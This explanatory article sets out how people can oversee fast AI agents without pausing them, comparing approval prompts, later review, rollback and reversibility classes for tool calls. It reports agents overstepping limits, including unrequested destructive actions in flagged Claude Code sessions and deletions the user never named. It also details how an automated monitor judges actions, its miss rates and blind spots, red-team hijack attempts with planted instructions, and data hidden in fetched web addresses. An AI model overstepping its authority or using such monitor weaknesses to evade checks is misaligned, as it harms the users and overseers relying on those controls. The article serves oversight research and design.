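# Overseeing fast AI agents without pausing them

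## What it means to oversee an agent without stopping it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. It chooses the steps itself and often takes them faster than a person could read a description of them. People oversee an agent by watching what it does and stepping in to prevent or limit harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity and judges it by whether harms become rarer or less severe. The simplest way to achieve this is to make the agent ask permission before it acts. But the agent then sits idle whenever the person is busy, asleep or overseeing other agents, and an owner whose competitors let their agents act without asking has a reason to drop the requirement.

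Other designs let the agent keep working. People can test its actions on a copy, delay when a change becomes final, keep a way to undo it, check the agent's work from a queue, or cap the amount of unchecked work.

### Agents, tool calls and effects

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model. H is the harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. E is the environment in which actions have consequences, and U is the user or institution that authorizes the agent to act. Zhu and Cai keep the people affected separate from U. For example, a customer who receives a wrong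 email gave the agent no authority and has no way to control it.

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it proposes an operation by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the operation and gives its details, such as the item number and new price for a price change. AI Engineer explains in a guide for developers that application code performs the call if it accepts it, then returns the result to the model. The service that receives the call, such as a database or mail server, can also check who is calling and refuse.

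Zhu and Cai want to separate the model's proposal, the harness's policy decision and the service's final authorization, because a well-formed call can still be wrong, and a series of individually permitted calls can have a combined effect that nobody would have permitted. Some agents instead operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. A click gives the harness much less information about what will happen than a call does, so automated checks are harder to write.

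A call's effect is the change it makes outside the agent, such as an edited file, a sent email or a payment. The commit is the moment the effect becomes final. In many systems an effect is final as soon as it happens, but an engineer can make the commit happen later, and several of the designs below depend on this.

Technical standards leave most of this to the developer. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets the model find and invoke tools by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe how people should be involved, so a product can use the protocol without involving them at all.

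### Whether the agent waits

Oversight is synchronous when the agent waits for a decision before each action, or each risky action, takes effect. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The trigger for the pause can be a rule written in advance, the agent's own uncertainty, or a coordinating program that detects odd behaviour or rising cost.

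Oversight is asynchronous when the agent keeps working while people check its actions, either before they become final or after they have happened. An automated check differs because a program or a second model allows or blocks the action when the agent attempts it, and no person takes part.

A person could carefully approve ten of an agent's actions a day, but could not approve thousands without losing the speed that made the agent worth buying. People who approve prompts all day also tend to stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers approval of every action impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends a mixture of approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, matched to the risk and reversibility of each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)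 calls approving every action "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans, acts and remembers across a long task, which is too strong because such an agent might take only a few actions a day.

Most agent actions nevertheless seem to have some human involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to a summary by the software vendor Darwin AI, only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, a category that included emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which could include many kinds of involvement.

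### In the loop and on the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes an attack, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model. In common usage, a human "on the loop" monitors a system that runs by itself and intervenes in exceptional cases.

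Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by causal role rather than position. A person is in the loop if the process produces no output without their contribution. When a person is on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, but they can prevent, modify or override the result. Baum and Laux place the border between two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation. At the first level, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, the human has a limited time to veto. Both systems could show the reviewer the same screen, but if the reviewer is away, the first does nothing and the second goes ahead.

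Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop oversight into three kinds. In synchronous oversight, a person monitors in real time and can intervene immediately. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs or audits from time to time. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets the range of permissible actions before the system runs, or between its runs. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, apply this division to their own action research, in which eight tutors spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. They class the tutors' work as asynchronous because a tutor who found a bad answer in the log could influence later answers, but the student had already received the bad one.

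Anticipatory oversight is the least familiar of the three. Baum and Laux illustrate it with a self-driving car. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust the distance at which the brakes engage still influences what the car does. They suggest that this kind of control may remain workable for agents that act too fast for the other two. However, it requires somebody to foresee the situation.

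Baum and Laux call oversight "synchronous" when a correction can still reach the decision itself. Their synchronous overseer watches an agent that keeps running, which would be asynchronous if the test were whether the agent waits. They call review of a batch of decisions before release "synchronous with latency". An agent that waits for approval has a human in the loop, and they place it outside the three-way division. Whether the agent waits determines much of the burden oversight puts on its owner, and whether the correction arrives before the effect determines how much harm oversight can prevent. Letting the agent keep working while its effects are held back does fairly well at both limiting the burden and preventing harm.

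### One price list, five designs

Suppose a tool shop uses an agent to edit its price list when suppliers change their prices, and then to email the customers who asked for news. The agent misplaces a decimal point and marks a €90 drill at €9.

In a shadow run, the agent reads the real supplier prices but writes its new list and its emails to a copy that no customer sees. An employee compares the copy with the list the shop used that day and finds the €9 drill, but has nothing to undo.

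With a late commit, the agent finishes the list and the emails, then moves on to the next supplier. The shop's system holds both as staged effects (prepared and recorded, but not released) until five o'clock. If somebody removes the drill before then, the system releases neither the price nor the email.

With rollback, the new prices go live immediately, and the shop keeps yesterday's list so it can restore it with one command. The shop cannot unsend the emails, so those need compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as sending a correction with a voucher.

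A review queue lists the agent's changes as they go live, riskiest first, and an employee checks them while the agent keeps working. A 90% price cut should appear near the top, but what the employee can still do about it depends on how many customers have already ordered at that price.

With an action budget, the shop estimates the cost of undoing each unreviewed change and caps the total at, say, €2,000. Once the agent reaches the cap, it can keep drafting but can't publish or send anything more until an employee has reviewed part of the backlog.

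Real systems combine these. The shop might test the agent in a shadow run for a month, then let prices go live with rollback and hold only the emails.

### What makes control meaningful

An employee with access to the queue may still have no control over the agent. To change what the agent does, the employee needs information about its actions, time to judge them, the authority to overrule them, and a way of doing so that affects the outcome.

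Oversight can fail because the overseer gets too little detail or too much. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong figure in a single call, while an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

When an agent does not wait, people must correct a harmful action within the undo window, the period in which the shop can still reverse or offset the action at an accepted cost. That window must be longer than the detection delay, which is the time until someone able to act on the problem notices it, plus the time needed to decide and carry out the correction. If customers start ordering the €9 drill within twenty minutes and the employee opens the queue once an hour, even a skilled and well-meaning employee cannot reliably act in time. Workload also affects how long a correction takes. The European Data Protection Supervisor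 (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, easily reached override buttons, and the authority to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal.

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recounts a case that shows why that last item matters. In 2020, Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, even if its members understood the algorithm's flaws.

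In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require an overseer to have causal power, which excludes "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Similarly, Zhu and Cai class a request that arrives after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Sterz and colleagues also require epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Both self-control and intentions change over time on the job. Watching a reliable machine is dull, and Mitchell and colleagues add that long reliance on automation erodes the skills an overseer needs.

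*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) examines whether a person who is nowhere near an action can be in control of it, in the case of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has causal influence and little else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. They turned these two requirements into conditions on a system.

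The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that meets this condition would have behaved differently, in the right way, if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but relied on the snow in the background and so would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The shop's agent could likewise set correct prices for a month by copying the supplier's column, and then copy a misprint. The reasons of designers or lawmakers can count as well as the operator's. Tracking does not make a system good, since a weapon that carries out an unlawful attack satisfies the condition if the commander wanted that attack.

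The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible. The usual example is a drunk driver, who was unfit to drive at the moment of the crash but is responsible for the earlier choice to drink. Tracing fails when one person understands the system and another accepts the responsibility. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. In the shop, the vendor's engineer knows that the agent mishandles decimal points, but the manager who answers to customers does not.

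Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of the effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control does not require closeness in space or time, which is the best philosophical support for asynchronous oversight. However, they do not accept that a correct procedure is enough, because the people following it may be unable to judge the machine in front of them. They also do not specify how much responsiveness is sufficient, saying that it depends on the context. A shop could satisfy both conditions fairly well and still have nobody able to stop a particular email, so oversight must also meet the practical requirements of information, time, authority and means.

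### Trading and software operations as precedents

People were supervising machines that act faster than they do long before AI agents existed. Trading programs react to prices in a fraction of a second. The firms that run them set limits on orders and losses in advance, watch running totals, and keep a kill switch, which stops the program at once and cancels its pending orders. Teams that run large websites often use a canary release, in which they send a change to a small share of users or machines first and expand it only if measurements stay normal. Otherwise they roll back to the earlier version. Both fields have had expensive failures to learn from. Trading firms also face the same competitive pressure as agent owners, since a firm that stops its program leaves the trades to its rivals.

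The comparison with trading programs is weaker when it comes to the range of possible actions. A trading program places, changes and cancels orders, each with a price and a quantity, so a single monetary limit constrains much of its behaviour. Developers build agents to be flexible, and as Mitchell and colleagues observe, nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents, which may work in novel situations and take irreversible actions. Zhu and Cai give the example of an online marketplace where software agents can hire people. A study of 303 tasks posted there attributed 99 to the channels that programs use. If a kill switch stops an agent after it has hired someone, that person may still carry out the task.

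An agent's bad actions are also harder to identify than bad trades. A bad trade usually shows up as a loss in an account the firm already watches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overseers of an agent need a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones, but most office work has no ready-made signal of this kind. The methods of trading and software operations should therefore transfer best to agents with a few well-defined tools, such as the agent that keeps the price list, and less well as the owner adds more tools.

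## Working out what a pause costs and what it prevents

An approval step is worth its delay if it prevents more loss than the waiting costs. Suppose each request makes the agent wait for w hours, and an hour of the agent's work is worth v dollars. A fraction p of its actions are harmful, each harmful action loses L dollars if it goes ahead, and the person who approves actions catches a fraction c of the harmful ones. Asking about an action then pays for itself when

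c × p × L > w × v

An owner can get w from the agent's logs and make a fair guess at v. The catch rate c is much harder to learn, because an approved harmful action looks like any other approved action until the damage shows up.

### What waiting costs

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. But the agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person's input, according to an article on the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

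That 80% includes much more than time spent waiting for approval. Elapsed time keeps running while the employee is at lunch or asleep, so a session left open overnight can add hours of harmless waiting. The researchers left out waits of more than 30 minutes when they counted agents' working hours, according to a Korean developer forum's summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), but that is a separate measure. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, also mentions agents waiting for instructions, for confirmation of a result and for the next direction. Anthropic's staff had already handed most approvals to an automated check, so removing approval steps would probably have recovered little of the waiting time.

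An idle agent may be only a small loss. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle hours overstate the loss when an engineer can start a second session while the first one waits.

Output is a better measure of what pauses take away than idle time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before most commands. In auto mode, now the default, an automated check decides instead (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Among customers on team and enterprise plans, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests, which are code changes put forward for review. Taken at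 face value, a 25% gain means that approvals had been reducing these users' output by a fifth. That is a substantial loss, though far smaller than 80% idle time would imply. This estimate may still be too high, since the keenest users are likely to adopt auto mode first, and more pull requests do not always mean more useful software. All these figures come from one company's data about its own staff and product.

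Approvals also use up the reviewer's attention. Hochstein highlights the study's estimates of how long employees would need just to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is about two and a half times the number of hours in a week. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Answering every such request leaves less time for the few that matter.

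In some businesses a delay costs far more than the agent's hourly rate. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measures an extreme case, using London Stock Exchange records of both successful and failed orders. When a price is about to change, several firms race to trade at the old price or to cancel their orders at it. These races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth very little, but there was about one a minute for each of the largest British stocks, and the paper estimates that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. A firm that waited for a person would lose every race, even if the person took only a second. Most agent work loses less from a delay. A code change that arrives six minutes late, for example, is usually worth almost as much as one that arrives on time. The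 value of v therefore depends on whether a rival can take the opportunity during the pause.

### What people catch

Anthropic tested the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

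The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well however long the session had lasted.

Putting a person behind the check would have added almost nothing in this experiment. Testers blocked only 6 commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that a tester approved. Using both would therefore have caught 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

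The testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer may look harder at a command that could delete a week of their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how often either side refused harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers, such as fast clickers reaching their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The gap is so wide that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but a developer's catch rate on real work could be well above 13.6%.

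Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

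Unlike the experiment, these sessions had real consequences, but users had chosen their own mode. Some users go back to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

### How the automated check decides

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the launch of auto mode to 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which a classifier, a language model, judges certain actions before they run. Many actions skip this check. The agent can read files and search text freely because these operations change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits and reverse them with version control (software that records every earlier state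 of the code). Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the classifier.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning step by step, which clears most of the false alarms. It compares the action with a list of more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, such as mass deletion, switching off logs or sending private data to outsiders, and then checks whether the user authorized it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

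The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it into a bad decision. It does not receive the results of tool calls either, which keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file. Without those results, if the agent deletes a job whose name the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. A separate program scans incoming results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

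When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. If there is no user interface, it ends the run instead.

The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, but it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The user could often have settled that at once, so asking people "did you mean this?" may be more useful than asking them whether a command looks dangerous.

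Outside evidence on the check is mixed. An independent test on 128 ambiguous operations tasks in spring 2026 reported a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the check with synthetic examples built to get past it, and changes made in response cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tried 720 times to hijack recent Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions and never succeeded. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent confirmation and notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He doubts, for example, that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in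 running a project's tests.

### A day of approvals

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and waits six minutes each time. That adds up to 20 hours of waiting across several sessions, which costs $200 a day at $10 per agent-hour. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of these actions would lose $5,000. Without oversight, the owner can expect a harmful action about every five days, or an average loss of $1,000 a day.

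At the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6%, approval costs the owner $200 and prevents $136 of that loss. At the 5% rate seen after 50 prompts, which may be more realistic for someone who answers 200 a day, it prevents only $50. A check that catches 89% prevents $890 and causes almost no waiting. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would raise less than one false alarm a day.

With these numbers, approval breaks even at a catch rate of 20%. If the reviewer replied within 30 seconds, the waiting would cost about $17 a day, but somebody would have to spend 100 minutes a day on prompts, which adds $100 at $60 an hour. Approval would then be just worthwhile at a catch rate of 13.6%, but not at 5%. If we counted only the cost of waiting, it would seem worthwhile even at 5%.

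People also switch off tedious approvals. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, so the approval step catches nothing in those sessions.

### Asking about fewer actions

The owner can save most of the $200 by having the agent ask only about irreversible actions. If those make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, the agent in the example makes 1.6 requests a day and waits just under ten minutes for answers, which costs $1.60.

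How much loss this prevents depends on which actions cause the harm. If every $5,000 loss came from an irreversible action, the reviewer would still see every dangerous action, and with fewer than two prompts a day would have little reason to approve them out of habit. Even a 17% catch rate would prevent $170 a day. But if harmful actions were spread evenly over everything the agent does, the reviewer would see fewer than one in a hundred of them.

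The 0.8% is also an average over a particular mix of work. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and nearly half came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. The tool shop's agent sends many emails to customers, so its share would be much higher.

In the same study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the agent's work between two user messages). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

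That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% they stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. The study cannot show whether the interruptions prevented harm.

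The engineers Vorwerck interviewed have each kept a few pauses by choice. One engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code himself before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the check approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

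People may also judge better when the request is larger. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are presumably about taste or technical approach rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans. Reviewing a plan also requires only one pause for a whole task.

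### When checking later costs less

Reviewing an action after it has happened removes the wait, but the harm can grow until somebody finds it. If a harmful action costs h dollars an hour, the detection delay is D hours, and U dollars of the damage cannot be undone however early anyone notices, then

loss from one harmful action = h × D + U

D includes any time the correction takes. Later review is better when the expected loss under this formula, plus the cost of reviewing, is smaller than the cost of waiting for approval plus the loss from harmful actions the approver misses.

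Suppose the $5,000 loss in the example consists of $1,000 lost immediately and $500 for each hour until somebody notices, for up to eight hours. Suppose also that later review eventually finds every harmful action. The table compares the average daily cost of several arrangements, excluding reviewers' pay.

| Arrangement | Waiting | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
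| Approval that catches 13.6% | $200 | $864 | $1,064 |
| Approval that catches 89% | $200 | $110 | $310 |
| Later review after two hours | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Automated check that catches 89% | about $0 | $110 | $110 |
| Automated check, then later review after two hours | about $0 | $44 | $44 |

Later review works much better than an approver who clicks through by habit. Compared with an exceptionally careful approver who catches 89% of harmful actions, it works better only if the detection delay is under about 66 minutes. If the reviewer notices only half of the harmful actions, the rest each cause the full $5,000 of harm, and the expected harm rises from $400 to $700 a day.

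The size of U, the irreversible part of the damage, can be enough to decide between approval and later review. If the agent publishes a password or sends customer records to a stranger, nearly all the damage happens at once, so finding out two minutes later prevents very little of it. When U is close to the whole $5,000, later review is barely better than no oversight, but approval is still worth its cost at any catch rate above 20%.

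The detection delay depends on how people use the agent. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who checks the result of each turn will usually find a mistake quickly. The longest one in a thousand turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The Nuro engineer has since left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If an agent running overnight does something harmful at 11 p.m. and nobody looks until 8 a.m., the delay is nine hours, and in this example later review would save nothing.

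These sums all use averages, which are least reliable for rare and very large losses. Suppose one action in 100,000 would cost $1 million. At 200 actions a day, this adds $2,000 a day to the expected loss, twice all the harm in the example so far. But such an action would come up only about once in 500 days, so the owner would have a roughly even chance of running the agent for a year without seeing one.

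## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An owner who wants the agent to ask only about irreversible actions must first decide which actions are irreversible. Ordinary permissions don't help much, because they determine whether the agent may call a tool, not whether anyone could repair a mistake made with it.

### Five classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five Reversibility Classes for tool calls. Each class describes what happens when a call works as requested, so the scheme does not cover malfunctioning tools. The examples below apply the classes to the tool shop's agent.

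| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a supplier's price list |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put everything back exactly as it was | Editing a draft that no outsider can see |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ordering stock that the supplier will take back for a fixed fee |
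| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing an employee's access to the shop's accounts |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing customers |

Exact restoration (R1) has three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log might meet only the first requirement. It can show that the agent changed a drill's price from €90 to €9, but it doesn't give anyone permission to change the price back, and customers may already have seen the €9 price.

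Because of the third requirement, a message to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar four-class scheme but counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. The paper studies agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task, and in those cases a correction is often enough. For oversight, the stricter class is safer because a correction doesn't help a customer whose data went to a stranger.

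The strict rule also has a drawback. Taken literally, it would put every price change on a website in R4, together with leaked passwords, because prices are content meant for outsiders. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

### Labels that tools already carry

Reading a tool's class from its label would be quicker. The Model Context Protocol lets a server, the program that offers tools to an agent, attach four hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. But nothing enforces the hints, and a dishonest server could label a file-deleting tool as read-only. The protocol's maintainers therefore tell developers not to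 rely on hints from untrusted servers.

Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers at random from the protocol's official registry and found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools and found a usable destructive or non-destructive label on only 12.9%. Even a complete set of hints leaves out how to undo a call, what that would cost and how long it would remain possible.

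The software that runs agents mostly ignores the labels. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 41 popular open-source programs and developer kits that connect agents to tools. In 39, a destructive label did not affect whether the user had to approve an ordinary call, and 32 had no approval step by default. On the server side, an estimated 70% of destructive tools had neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label.

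Yao and colleagues then paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in their sample. In 60.7% of pairs, the tool could run without enforced human approval. If every application asked before using any tool not labeled safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. However, for tools that had looked dangerous but turned out not to be, the applications would ask in 82.6% of pairs instead of 32.5%. An owner who relies only on this cautious default will get many unnecessary prompts, which teach people to approve without reading.

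A tool's description is also an unreliable guide to whether its actions can be undone. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that the descriptions of 9.93% of tools did not match what their code did. Classifying tools by the effects their code can have is more reliable. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, does this automatically and does not let tools set their own class.

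### How well the classes hold up

Waghmare and Sufi have put 536 tools from 20 servers into a public registry. They class 62.1% as R0, 5.8% as R1, 3.4% as R2, 7.3% as R3 and 21.5% as R4. Each tool counts once in these percentages, but agents use some tools far more than others, so the R4 figure is compatible with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible.

Of these tools, 481 had their own hints that could be compared with the registry. The hints and the registry disagreed on 118 of them (24.5%). The hints gave a more cautious class for 85 tools and a less cautious one for 33, including ten that the hints marked as read-only and the registry marked as irreversible. Hints can never produce R2 because they cannot express compensation.

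A disagreement does not show which side is wrong, because the registry is a draft that its makers wrote with AI assistance. In its only human review so far, Sufi covered 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 he rated, 75 kept their class, 67 moved up and six moved down.

Most of the agreement was at the two ends of the scale. Sufi kept the registry's class for 58 of 68 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 17 of 80 in the three classes between them. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, he left only one in R1. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An owner can fairly easily recognize actions that change nothing or can't be undone, but a claim that something can be restored needs its own evidence.

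Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and counted where different rules would have required approval. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and in 29 the researchers could trace the success to a particular action. A simple rule covering every write would have required approval for 18 of those 29 actions, while the researchers' own rule would have required it for all 29.

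Their rule did not reduce the number of prompts. On the 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. A third rule, which prompted only for high-severity actions, would have produced 1,087 but caught only nine of the attack actions.

The improvement from 18 to 29 came from an extra rule that tracks the session, not from the five classes. Once an agent has read data, the rule treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such a call, since an agent can hide data in the address it requests. When the researchers treated web fetches as ordinary reads, their system caught 18 again. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. "Caught" means only that the system would have asked a person, who might still have approved the call.

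Refusing hard-to-undo calls avoids the prompts but obstructs legitimate work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that looks for a good sequence of steps to reverse each call and blocks the call if it finds none. In tests of six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, average task scores rose with the check in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tasks, the check helped the four weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, so the check may have been more useful than they suggest, but it clearly blocked useful actions by capable agents.

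### Why the same call can change class

A call's arguments can change its class. A file-editing tool may have a preview mode that doesn't change the file, so a preview is R0 and an edit is at least R1. These options are easy to miss. During the review of the registry, the AI proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. Database queries that begin with SELECT usually only read data, but they can also call functions that write data.

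An action that can be undone may be unsafe to undo if other people have made edits since. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, then played a colleague by editing another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This removed both edits. A method that merged the changes kept the colleague's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it had to leave the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then matched its starting state, so the undo would have passed a simple before-and-after comparison.

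Disclosure matters even when the visible change is easy to reverse. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a company that withdraws an offer to a supplier after the supplier has acted on it. They call this "phantom compensation" because the withdrawal succeeds but the offer's consequences outside the company remain.

The undo window can also depend on how an action is carried out. Railway, a cloud hosting company, lets customers delete a storage volume on its website or through its programming interface (API). In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on the company's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume through the API on 13 April 2026. An employee replied that volumes deleted on the website could be recovered for 48 hours, but that the API deleted them immediately and permanently.

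### Why reversibility is not severity

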